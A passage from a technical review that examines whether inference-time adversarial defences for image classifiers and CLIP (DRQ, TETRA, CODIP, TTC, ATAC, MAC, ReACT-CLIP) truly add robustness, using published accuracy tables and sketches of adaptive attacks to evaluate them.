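In this two-class setting, any gain must come from unconverged steps or from curvature near the image, meaning that the score changes at different rates towards "cat" and towards "dog". This two-class result is only an illustration, since real images also have limits on their colour values and real classifiers have more classes. With three classes, a gain is possible even if the scores are linear. Suppose an attacked cat picture has probabilities of 0.36 for "ship", 0.33 for "cat" and 0.31 for "dog", and the scores for "cat" and "dog" rise and fall together. A change towards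 "cat" has to overcome only "ship", but a change towards "ship" has to overcome both animals. If the animal scores rise by 2 per unit of distance while the ship score falls by 2, and γ is 1, the distances are 0.40 to either animal and 0.58 to "ship". TETRA would reject "ship", but it could not tell the cat from a dog.

Re-ranking can also produce a measured gain when curvature doesn't favour the true class. Suppose it moves the border near each image by a small random amount, equally often in the right and wrong directions. An attack on the base classifier has left 250 of 1,000 images just past the old border, and the others are far from it. About 125 of the 250 return to their true class and no other image changes, so accuracy rises by about 12.5 points. The new border is no better than the old one, and an attack on the full method would find the new border.

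### The case for information in the gradients

The best evidence that the searches find useful information comes from unattacked images. DRQ's gains of 7 to 18 points on rotated images cannot come from an attack that stopped too early. Schwinn and colleagues also found that DRQ raised an adversarially trained ImageNet network's accuracy from 31.4% to 33.3% on drawings, paintings and other renditions of the ImageNet classes. On natural photographs that people recognise but networks often misclassify, accuracy rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. Random noise could not replace DRQ's searches, so the direction of the search matters.

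If the searches added much information about the true class, though, they should also correct mistakes on unaltered images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks misclassify between 8% and 17% of those images, but DRQ raised clean accuracy by at most 0.17 points on these networks. CODIP lowered clean accuracy on every adversarially trained network that Blau and colleagues tested.

The choice of norm also complicates this explanation. On images corrupted by noise, blur or simulated bad weather, ℓ2 searches raised the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 71.96% to 73.20%, but ℓ∞ searches lowered it to 70.08%. On attacked images, ℓ∞ searches raised accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 5.9 for ℓ2 searches. This suggests that the gains on attacked and corrupted images have partly different causes.

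Blau and colleagues tested whether TETRA depends on perceptually aligned gradients (PAG) by applying it to a WideResNet-28-10 that had not been adversarially trained. TETRA lowered the network's clean accuracy from 95.26% to 93.04% and raised its accuracy under each of four attacks from 0.00% to between 1.10% and 1.24%. They concluded that TETRA works only on classifiers with PAG.

The result shows that TETRA needs something ordinary training doesn't provide, but it doesn't show that this is PAG, because the two kinds of network also differ in robustness. An attack can make an ordinary network extremely confident in the wrong class, and TETRA then barely has to change the image to reach that class. We would expect accuracies like 93% and 1% if TETRA nearly always repeated the network's own prediction.

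The test also cannot rule out weak attacks as the source of the gains on robust networks. An ordinary network's decision boundary is usually much closer to the image than the attack radius, so even one large gradient step can carry the image far past it. On a robust network, the same attack may only just succeed. A better test of PAG would compare networks with similar robust accuracy but differently aligned gradients. Testing the network that Ganz and colleagues trained for aligned gradients, without adversarial training, would at least separate the effect of PAG from that of adversarial training.

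### The case for smoothing

If most attacked images lie in small regions where the classifier is wrong, a method that examines nearby inputs has a good chance of correcting the predictions. The Hedge Defense experiments found that wrong predictions were unstable in this way. DRQ also became more accurate when its exploration search favoured broad regions over narrow peaks.

Schwinn and colleagues' theory also supports this explanation, and part of it holds even if the pocket isn't bowl-shaped. If no point within a distance of 2R from an image gives the true class a lower probability than the image itself does, DRQ never lowers that probability, whatever the value of α.

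However, typical attacked images probably don't meet the theory's conditions. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, R is 16/255, so the attacked image would have to be the worst one within 32/255 of itself, but the attacker searched only within 8/255 of the original. Attacks with a radius of 32/255 reduced the fast-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero, so there are almost certainly images within that distance on which the network is more confidently wrong. DRQ may still smooth real pockets, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

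### The case for weak attacks

Croce and colleagues' re-evaluation is the strongest support for this explanation, because several defences showed gains about as large as TETRA's and then lost them. The table compares the defences' results on images made against the base classifier with their results under the strongest attack Croce and colleagues tried.

| Defence and dataset | Base classifier | Defence, attack on the base classifier | Defence, strongest attack |
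|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, CIFAR-10 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Hedge Defense, CIFAR-10 | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Contrastive purification, CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 67.0% | 58.4% |
| AID-Purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| AID-Purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |

Hedge Defense appeared to gain 2.9 points and the other methods 6.7 to 9.0, but none of these gains remained under stronger attacks. TETRA gained 6.1 to 9.4 points on seen CIFAR-10 threats in the kind of test that produced those apparent gains. On the two ℓ∞-trained networks, TETRA regained 23% and 24% of the accuracy lost to the attack. SODEF also regained about 23% before it was tested against the stronger attack.

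This similarity shows that a gain of this size is weak evidence of robustness when the attack targets only the base classifier. It does not prove that TETRA's gain is false. Unlike TETRA, the other defences do not compare changes towards every class, and TETRA regained 44% and 52% of the lost accuracy on the two ℓ2-trained networks.

A real gain can also look much larger than it is. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the base classifier for AID-Purifier had 10.5% robust accuracy. With the defence added, accuracy was 62.0% on images made to fool that classifier, a gain of about 52 points. When Croce and colleagues attacked the defence directly, accuracy was 29.1%, a gain of about 19 points.

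### DRQ's accuracy by attack

DRQ offers the best chance to separate the explanations, because Schwinn and colleagues reported its accuracy against each attack on the fast-trained CIFAR-10 network. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that DRQ regained with ℓ∞ searches. Lost accuracy is the base classifier's clean accuracy (83.34%) minus its accuracy under attack.

| Attack | Base classifier | DRQ with ℓ2 | DRQ with ℓ∞ | Share regained with ℓ∞ |
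|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 44.35% | 70.19% | 71.43% | 69% |
| Square Attack | 51.22% | 70.00% | 72.28% | 66% |
| APGD with DLR loss | 47.05% | 51.64% | 62.27% | 42% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 45.83% | 49.93% | 58.97% | 35% |
| PGD-noise (adaptive) | 46.77% | 48.68% | 52.62% | 16% |
| PGD-attack (adaptive) | 53.59% | 54.05% | 53.73% | under 1% |
| Worst case over all attacks | 43.37% | 43.39% | 48.52% | 13% |

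DRQ regained about two thirds of the accuracy lost to FAB and to Square Attack, which do little more than cause an error. It regained only around 40% of the accuracy lost to APGD, which is designed to raise the loss instead. This difference would be expected if many of the corrections depend on the image being close to the decision boundary.

APGD with cross-entropy and PGD-noise fooled the base classifier about equally often, but DRQ gained 13.1 points against APGD and only 5.9 against PGD-noise. PGD-noise searches for images that stay misclassified when noise is added, and the errors it caused were harder to undo.

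PGD-attack is the least effective attack in the table against the base classifier, yet DRQ gained just 0.14 points against it. This attack looks for images that stay wrong under small adversarial changes, which is nearly the same stability that DRQ measures. If DRQ's gains come from smoothing, this result is expected, because DRQ should have no advantage once the region of error is wide enough. If the searches gave DRQ separate information about the true class, it should have corrected some of these errors, but on this network any corrections were almost exactly offset by new mistakes.

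DRQ still has a worst-case gain of 5.15 points because PGD-attack doesn't find a wide region of error around every image. On some images, only the other attacks fool the base classifier, and DRQ corrects some of those errors. Either these images have no wide regions of error within reach, or PGD-attack failed to find them. An attack that used DRQ's scores might find more of these regions.

The differences between the attacks are a reason to suspect this. On the base classifier, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 44.35%, and combining all the attacks lowered it by only one more point. On DRQ with ℓ∞ searches, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 52.62%, and combining the attacks lowered it by another 4.1 points. The attacks evidently fooled DRQ on different images, so none of them came close to finding all its weaknesses, and a further attack would probably find more.

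With ℓ2 searches, DRQ gained accuracy against each of the six attacks in the table, including almost 26 points against FAB, but its worst-case accuracy rose by only 0.02 points. A defence can thus improve accuracy against each attack separately and still add almost no protection beyond its base classifier against an attacker who can try all six.

### The direction of DRQ's corrections

Schwinn and colleagues also examined whether DRQ reverses the attack. For images that the base classifier got wrong and DRQ got right, they compared the direction from the original image to the attacked image with the direction from the attacked image to the point where DRQ measured the winning class's score. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

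The average was negative for every attack and lowest for PGD-noise. Schwinn and colleagues concluded that DRQ partly reverses the attack's change. They suggest that few directions lead out of the wide regions that PGD-noise finds, so DRQ has to reverse the change more directly. For the other attacks, more directions restore the correct class.

This fits how the results vary by attack. FAB and Square Attack produce images that DRQ can correct without closely retracing the attack. DRQ succeeds much less often on images that can only be corrected by retracing the attack more directly.

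If DRQ's change is as long as the attack's, the cosine between the two must be below −0.5 for the new point to be closer to the original image than the attacked image was. At a cosine of −0.3, the new point is about 1.18 times as far from the original. A negative cosine alone therefore does not show that DRQ gets closer to the original image, although the paper's figure caption suggests that it does.

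The analysis also includes only images that DRQ corrected. Any search that raises the true class's probability will tend to oppose an attack that lowered it, so the cosine might be negative on uncorrected images too. Measuring the cosine on DRQ's failures would show whether corrections succeed because they reverse the attack.

### Whether an attack on the whole of CODIP is possible

There is no comparable table for CODIP. Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on the base classifier, because they considered attacking the full method computationally impossible. The main paper refers to a white-box attack in an appendix but gives no result from it.

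They cite three earlier papers as precedents, but at least two of them offer little support. One introduced PAT, a form of adversarial training with no extra inference step, so an attack on its classifier is an attack on the whole method. Another introduced the defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. Its developers did attack the whole defence, using BPDA and EOT.

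Croce and colleagues later attacked the same denoising defence with exact gradients. They averaged the gradient over 200 random runs of the defence at each of 10 attack steps, or 2,000 runs per image. Accuracy fell to less than half the reported figure. One run of this defence takes 176 times as long as the base classifier, which is longer than CODIP takes on either of the two smaller CIFAR-10 networks.

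CODIP uses no random numbers, so an attacker would not need to average over many runs. A 100-step attack with BPDA would run CODIP once per step, or 100,000 times for 1,000 images. By comparison, Blau and colleagues ran it 50,000 times per network in their CIFAR-10 test, which used 10,000 images in five conditions, and 250,000 times per network in their ImageNet test. If a forward pass takes 5 milliseconds, the attack on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 would take less than 18 hours, even with one image at a time.

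An attacker could save more by choosing one wrong class in advance. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the attacker wants CODIP to output "dog". At each step, the attacker would run only these two searches and treat the changed images they produce as fixed. The distances then have simple gradients:

direction = (x_dog − x) / d_dog − (x_cat − x) / d_cat

Here x is the current image, x_dog and x_cat are the changed images, and d_dog and d_cat are their distances from x. A small move in this direction brings x closer to x_dog relative to x_cat. The attacker then clips the result to the allowed radius and repeats both searches. With 30 gradient steps per search, 100 attack steps take 6,000 gradient steps per image. PGD-attack, which Schwinn and colleagues ran against DRQ, takes about 3,000.

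This attack might not work well. The searches start again from the new image after every step, so the changed images move too, and on a strongly curved network the approximate gradient could point the wrong way. Exact gradients would avoid the approximation, but the attack would have to compute them back through all 30 steps of each search. They might vanish or explode, as they did for DRQ, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Saving only the intermediate images and recomputing the rest reduces the memory needed but increases the runtime. A good attack on the full method is therefore difficult, but the computation required does not rule it out.

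Researchers could learn a lot about the weak-attack explanation from a simpler test, in which they run CODIP on the highest-loss images that APGD finds against the base classifier. SODEF's gain disappeared in this same test. The test requires no knowledge of CODIP and no gradients through it.

### Images made against other networks

The closest published substitute is the black-box test on ImageNet, for which Blau and colleagues generated the adversarial images using other networks. They used three attacks designed to transfer between networks, all with an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, so each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones. Admix mixes small amounts of other pictures into the image while computing the gradient. L2T learns which transformations to apply to the image during the attack.

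| Attack | ℓ2-trained: base | ℓ2-trained: CODIP Top-k | ℓ∞-trained: base | ℓ∞-trained: CODIP Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 89.40% | 87.80% | 91.10% | 91.00% |
| MI-FGSM | 79.70% | 80.60% | 83.40% | 84.70% |
| Admix | 74.20% | 76.40% | 78.30% | 80.00% |
| L2T | 73.10% | 74.30% | 76.30% | 78.30% |

Against black-box attacks, CODIP gained 0.9 to 2.2 points, which is 7% to 17% of the accuracy lost to the attacks. When AutoAttack targeted the base classifier on seen ImageNet threats, CODIP regained 34% to 55% of the lost accuracy on the four convolutional networks and about 22% on the two transformers. The smaller share regained against black-box attacks is consistent with the weak-attack explanation. It is also close to the 13% that DRQ regained in its worst-case test, but the networks, datasets and attacks are too different for this to mean much.

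The gains may also be small because the base classifiers made few errors in these tests, which left CODIP little to correct. Even L2T, which Blau and colleagues describe as the strongest of the three, left the ℓ∞-trained network with 76.30% accuracy. AutoAttack brought what appears to be the same network down to 12.84% at half the radius, although on a harder set of images.

The images that fooled the base classifiers may also have been unusually hard, since they were altered enough to fool a robust network that the attacker had never seen. The test was probably small, too. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests about 1,000 images, so the smallest gain would be nine more correct answers.

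## Inference-time correction in newer models, 2025 to 2026

Much of the recent research on inference-time defences uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder each output a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify an image, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. It can thus sort images into new classes without further training.

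*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports that CLIP's average accuracy across 16 datasets fell from 61.5% on clean images to 2.7% under a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/255. TeCoA, which adversarially fine-tunes the image encoder, raised robust accuracy to 26.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 40.3%.

This loss of clean accuracy is a major reason to correct images at inference instead. DRQ and TETRA run a separate search for every class, but most of the CLIP methods correct the image or its embedding once and then classify it as usual, so their runtime hardly depends on the number of classes.

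### Test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of an attacked image moves unusually little when they add weak random noise to the image. They call this false stability. In the earlier Hedge Defense experiments on adversarially trained classifiers, by contrast, wrong predictions on attacked images were easy to disturb.

Their explanation is that PGD follows the direction in which the embedding responds most strongly, while random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. This explanation is incomplete because a strong response in one direction doesn't imply a weak response in the others, but the measurements showed the effect on all 16 datasets.

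Their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), works as follows, with f as the image encoder:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to the image x and compute the relative movement of the embedding, τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise left in.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, starting from the noise and keeping the change δ within 4/255.
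4. Average the starting noise and the changes after each step, with most of the weight (87%) on the last one, and classify the result.

The search only moves the embedding away from its starting point. The formula doesn't include any class, so the new embedding may not be closer to the true class.

TTC raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. At 4/255, with five steps instead of two, it raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6%. But the extra steps did much more damage to clean images that TTC wrongly classified as attacked, and clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.7% to 34.0%.

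Xing and colleagues also added TTC to adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Against attacks of size 1/255, it raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points on TeCoA and 2.1 on a related model, PMG-AFT. On FARE, which was fine-tuned without class labels, it raised robust accuracy by 13.9 points, from 20.0% to 33.9%. TTC relies on the encoder's sensitivity to small changes in the image. Fine-tuning greatly reduces that sensitivity, but FARE keeps more of it than the other two models.

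Plain CLIP has almost no robustness on its own, but with TTC it scored higher than any of the fine-tuned models with TTC. The attacker in these tests knew the model's weights but nothing about TTC, so the ranking may reflect how easily each model's attacked images can be disturbed more than which combination is most robust.

Adversarial fine-tuning also does better in some other comparisons. On a group of general image datasets at 1/255, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports 58.9% robust accuracy for TeCoA on a small CLIP model. Hedge Defense reached 15.9% on the same model without fine-tuning, and R-TPT, which adjusts the text descriptions for each image, reached 41.9%. But on a larger CLIP model, R-TPT did better than TeCoA, with 76.8% against 72.9%.

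### Correcting the embedding with ATAC

TTC needs gradients for every image it counterattacks. *AGC* (2026) makes the same criticism of R-TPT and of TTP, which detects attacked images by how their embeddings shift when it adds a border. *ATAC* avoids gradients and corrects the embedding directly, using five altered copies of the image: one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It computes the difference between the original embedding f(x) and that of each copy xᵢ, and averages the differences:

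dᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ), d̄ = (1/5) Σ dᵢ

It then measures how well the individual differences agree with their average, using the mean cosine similarity between dᵢ and d̄. For a clean image, the differences should point in scattered directions. For an attacked image, they should agree, because every copy weakens the attack in a similar way. If the mean similarity is above 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with f(x) + 7d̄, and otherwise it leaves the embedding alone. (As printed, this formula moves the embedding away from the copies. The reasoning behind the method requires the opposite direction, so the sign is probably a mistake in the paper.)

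ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy across 13 datasets at 4/255, compared with 19.7% for TTC and 33.1% for R-TPT. It lowered clean accuracy from 62.6% to 60.2%. ATAC took 18 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 21 seconds for TTC and 4 seconds for CLIP alone.

These results are too good, since ATAC classified attacked images more accurately than undefended CLIP classified clean ones. Its developers suspected that the attack was revealing the correct class. An untargeted attack uses the true label to push the embedding away from the correct class, so the direction of the push contains information about that class, and ATAC can reverse the push.

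They tested this on six datasets with attacks that reveal more or less about the true label:

| Attack on undefended CLIP | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, radius 4/255 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| PGD, radius 127.5/255 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| PGD that stops at the first error | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| PGD that moves the embedding without using the label | 10.04% | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21% | 35.44% |

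ATAC did best when the attacker could change each colour value by up to half the full scale. A targeted attack, which requires no knowledge of ATAC, removed more than half of its measured accuracy.

Early stopping affects ATAC in the opposite way to the older methods. Croce and colleagues advise transferring the images with the highest loss, which revealed SODEF's weakness. Doing the same with ATAC would make it look better, because an attack that pushes an image further is easier to reverse.

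True robust accuracy can't rise with the attack radius, because an attacker who may change an image by up to 4/255 may also use any change of up to 1/255. ATAC's measured robust accuracy on the 13 datasets averaged 60.0% at 1/255 and 80.9% at 4/255, so the 4/255 figure must be at least 20 points too high.

ATAC's developers leave combining it with adversarial fine-tuning to future work, so there is no measured gain on a robust model.

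### Choosing whether and how strongly to correct

TTC's clean-accuracy losses come largely from its test for attacked images, and several 2026 papers replace that test. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that false stability reverses under stronger noise. With noise of up to 24/255, the embeddings of attacked images move much further than those of clean ones.

The drift gate adds noise once, measures how far the embedding moves, and runs an existing defence only if the distance exceeds 0.85. Replacing TTC's own test with the gate raised average clean accuracy across eight datasets from 61.7% to 73.2% and left average accuracy under attack almost unchanged, at 69.6%. The gate skipped correction for about 90% of clean images.

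The same experiments show how fragile the attacked images are. Undefended CLIP classified 0.01% of them correctly. Adding random noise of up to 48/255, with no gate and no search, raised this to 60.5%. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports that the anti-adversary layer raised CLIP's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 1.1% to 78.5%, even though the layer is supposed only to strengthen the prediction the model has already made. Its gradient steps probably move the image out of a small region of error, much as noise does.

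Malik and colleagues found that clean and attacked images don't separate in this way on two adversarially trained CLIP models, so the gate doesn't work there. This fits the older evidence that adversarial training removes small pockets of error. It also means the newest gated methods don't transfer to the robust classifiers that DRQ and TETRA were designed for.

Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, adjust the strength of TTC's correction. Their method, MAC, counterattacks both the image and one slightly altered copy, using four steps and a radius of 8/255. It then alters each of the two views again and measures how far its embedding moves, d. MAC multiplies the counterattack by a weight between 0 and 1:

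w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7) / 0.01))

Finally, it averages the class scores of the two views. The weight w rises from 0.12 at d = 0.68 to 0.88 at d = 0.72, so in practice the weighting is close to an on-off switch, although Kim and Um describe it as soft. MAC had 45.2% accuracy on ten datasets under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, compared with 6.8% for TTC. Its clean accuracy was within 0.2 points of CLIP's.

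ReACT-CLIP goes further and chooses a different correction for each image. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, built it on AOM, an earlier method that averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies and moves the original embedding towards that average and past it. More noise gives a stronger correction, which helps against large attacks but harms clean images. ReACT-CLIP therefore measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise, d_low, and under stronger noise, d_high. It uses their relative difference to set the noise level σ for the copies:

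r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

σ = 0.03 + 0.042r

The team fitted this line to attacked images from one dataset, at four radii from 1/255 to 16/255. A second measurement, J, compares CLIP's class probabilities for the image with those for a mildly altered copy. ReACT-CLIP corrects the embedding only if r + J is at least 0.7. This rule left 95% of correctly classified clean images uncorrected, compared with 74% for a rule based on r alone.

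The team also ran seven earlier inference-time defences at several radii. The table shows average accuracy on 12 datasets under a ten-step PGD attack on undefended CLIP. DefendCLIP is AOM with a gate based on r.

| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% |
| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% |
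| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| DefendCLIP | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 28.14% | 10.64% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

The older defences evidently worked best near the radius their developers had tuned them for. ReACT-CLIP's accuracy stays near 60%, even at 32/255. Malik and colleagues present this as stability, but it is also a warning sign, because accuracy under a suitable attack should fall towards zero as the radius grows, as it did for TTE and DRQ. MAC's rise from 23.7% to 33.3% is impossible for true robust accuracy, for the same reason as ATAC's rise.

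### Newer methods for ordinary classifiers

Researchers have also continued to work on classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, developed a relative of TTE. Stochastic resonance is a technique from signal processing that recovers fine detail by adding small disturbances to a signal and averaging the results. Here the disturbances are shifts of the image by whole pixels:

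1. Shift the image by every combination of up to d pixels horizontally and vertically, which gives N = (2d + 1)² versions.
2. Run each version through the network up to a chosen layer, which outputs a grid of features.
3. Shift each grid back so that all of them line up with the original image.
4. Average the grids and run the rest of the network once.

TTE averages only the final outputs. Lining up the features first lets the method average at an earlier layer and also work for tasks such as depth estimation, where position matters. If the attack's effects on the N versions are unrelated, averaging shrinks their typical size by a factor of √N, so nine versions would reduce it to a third. An attacker who knows the shifts can look for a change whose effects add up instead of cancelling out.

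Lao and colleagues tested the method on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where it gained between 5.7 and 7.2 points under AutoAttack:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 85.02% → 84.93% | 44.11% → 49.78% |
| WideResNet-34, TRADES | 84.92% → 85.03% | 46.81% → 54.02% |
| ResNet-18, MART | 83.07% → 82.70% | 44.27% → 50.72% |

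MART is a version of adversarial training that gives extra weight to images the network already misclassifies. The gains are similar in size to TETRA's on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that when networks misclassify attacked images, their predictions often have very low entropy, meaning high confidence, and that stronger attacks tend to lower the entropy further. Hedge Defense, by contrast, assumes that attacks leave the prediction uncertain. That is more plausible for an adversarially trained classifier, where an attack may only just succeed.

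REAL first changes the image to raise the entropy of the prediction, which is meant to undo the false confidence, and then changes it again to lower the entropy. It gives these two steps more weight when the original prediction is very confident, since that suggests a stronger attack. REAL also lowers the loss on a second task, such as reconstructing the image, that the network learned alongside classification. It is designed for networks trained this way, so unlike DRQ and TETRA, it can't simply run on an existing robust classifier.

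### What the attacker may know

Nearly all the CLIP results above come from attacks on the undefended model. Malik and colleagues defend this choice in their paper on the drift gate. CLIP's weights are public and many applications reuse the same encoder, so an attacker can prepare images against the public model without knowing which defence, if any, an application has added. They also note that the three defences they improve were evaluated with the same protocol, so the results are comparable.

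This describes some attackers reasonably well, and a defence that stops them is useful. The protocol also suits public models much better than private classifiers. But the developers of these defences publish their methods and often their code, and attackers would have good reason to study any defence that became popular. Malik and colleagues add that their gate only detects attacks and leaves the underlying defences unchanged, but an attacker who can keep the embedding's movement below 0.85 would still evade the gate, and the image would go straight to undefended CLIP.

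*ATAC* includes two attacks designed to exploit this kind of choice. Both replace the on-off threshold with a smooth function so that gradients can pass through it. The "avoid" attack looks for an image that fools ordinary CLIP while keeping the differences between copies scattered, so that ATAC makes no correction. The "lure" attack makes the differences agree, which triggers the correction, and maximises the classification loss after it. The avoid attack reduced ATAC's accuracy on six datasets from 76.7% to 24.3%, and the lure attack reduced it to 7.2%.

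Xing and colleagues outlined an adaptive attack on TTC that approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step, but gave no results for it. The ATAC paper reports similar attacks on TTC. Kim and Um used BPDA to attack all of MAC, and Lao and colleagues gave their attacker the gradients of every forward pass. The table uses the strongest reported adaptive attack for each CLIP method and 100 steps of PGD for stochastic resonance.

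| Defence | Model alone | Attack ignores the defence | Attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, CLIP, six datasets | under 0.1% | 16.46% | 1.28% |
| ATAC, CLIP, six datasets | under 0.1% | 76.67% | 7.21% |
| MAC, CLIP, ten datasets | 0.0% | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| Stochastic resonance, adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |

The three CLIP methods lost between 61% and 92% of their measured accuracy. Stochastic resonance kept about two thirds of its gain, 6.0 of 8.8 points. It has no gate to exploit and its shifts are fixed, so gradients pass through it easily, which makes the test more informative. But Lao and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results against the full method, and a stronger attack might reduce the gain further. TTE, the closest older method, gained about 2 points when AutoAttack was run against the full method.

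The adaptive tests on CLIP have weaknesses too. The attacks on ATAC used only ten steps, and the accuracies are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset. More steps could lower the remaining 7% accuracy. The developers count the attacker's extra computation as an advantage of ATAC, but an attack takes only about 0.65 seconds per image. Testing the full defence is clearly practical for methods that make one correction.

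An attacker can defeat some of these defences without knowing about them, so the disagreement about realism also matters less than it seems. Targeted attacks, early stopping and smaller radii are all standard choices, and each lowered ATAC's accuracy by 20 points or more. An attacker who can submit images to a service could try several of them and keep whatever works. A test that takes the worst result for each image across a range of ordinary attacks would still assume that the attacker doesn't know the defence, but it would give lower accuracy than most of these papers report.

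No outside team appears to have re-tested the CLIP defences on the scale of the 2022 study. The comparisons so far come from developers of competing methods, and in the ReACT-CLIP paper's comparisons, the attacker doesn't know about any of the defences.
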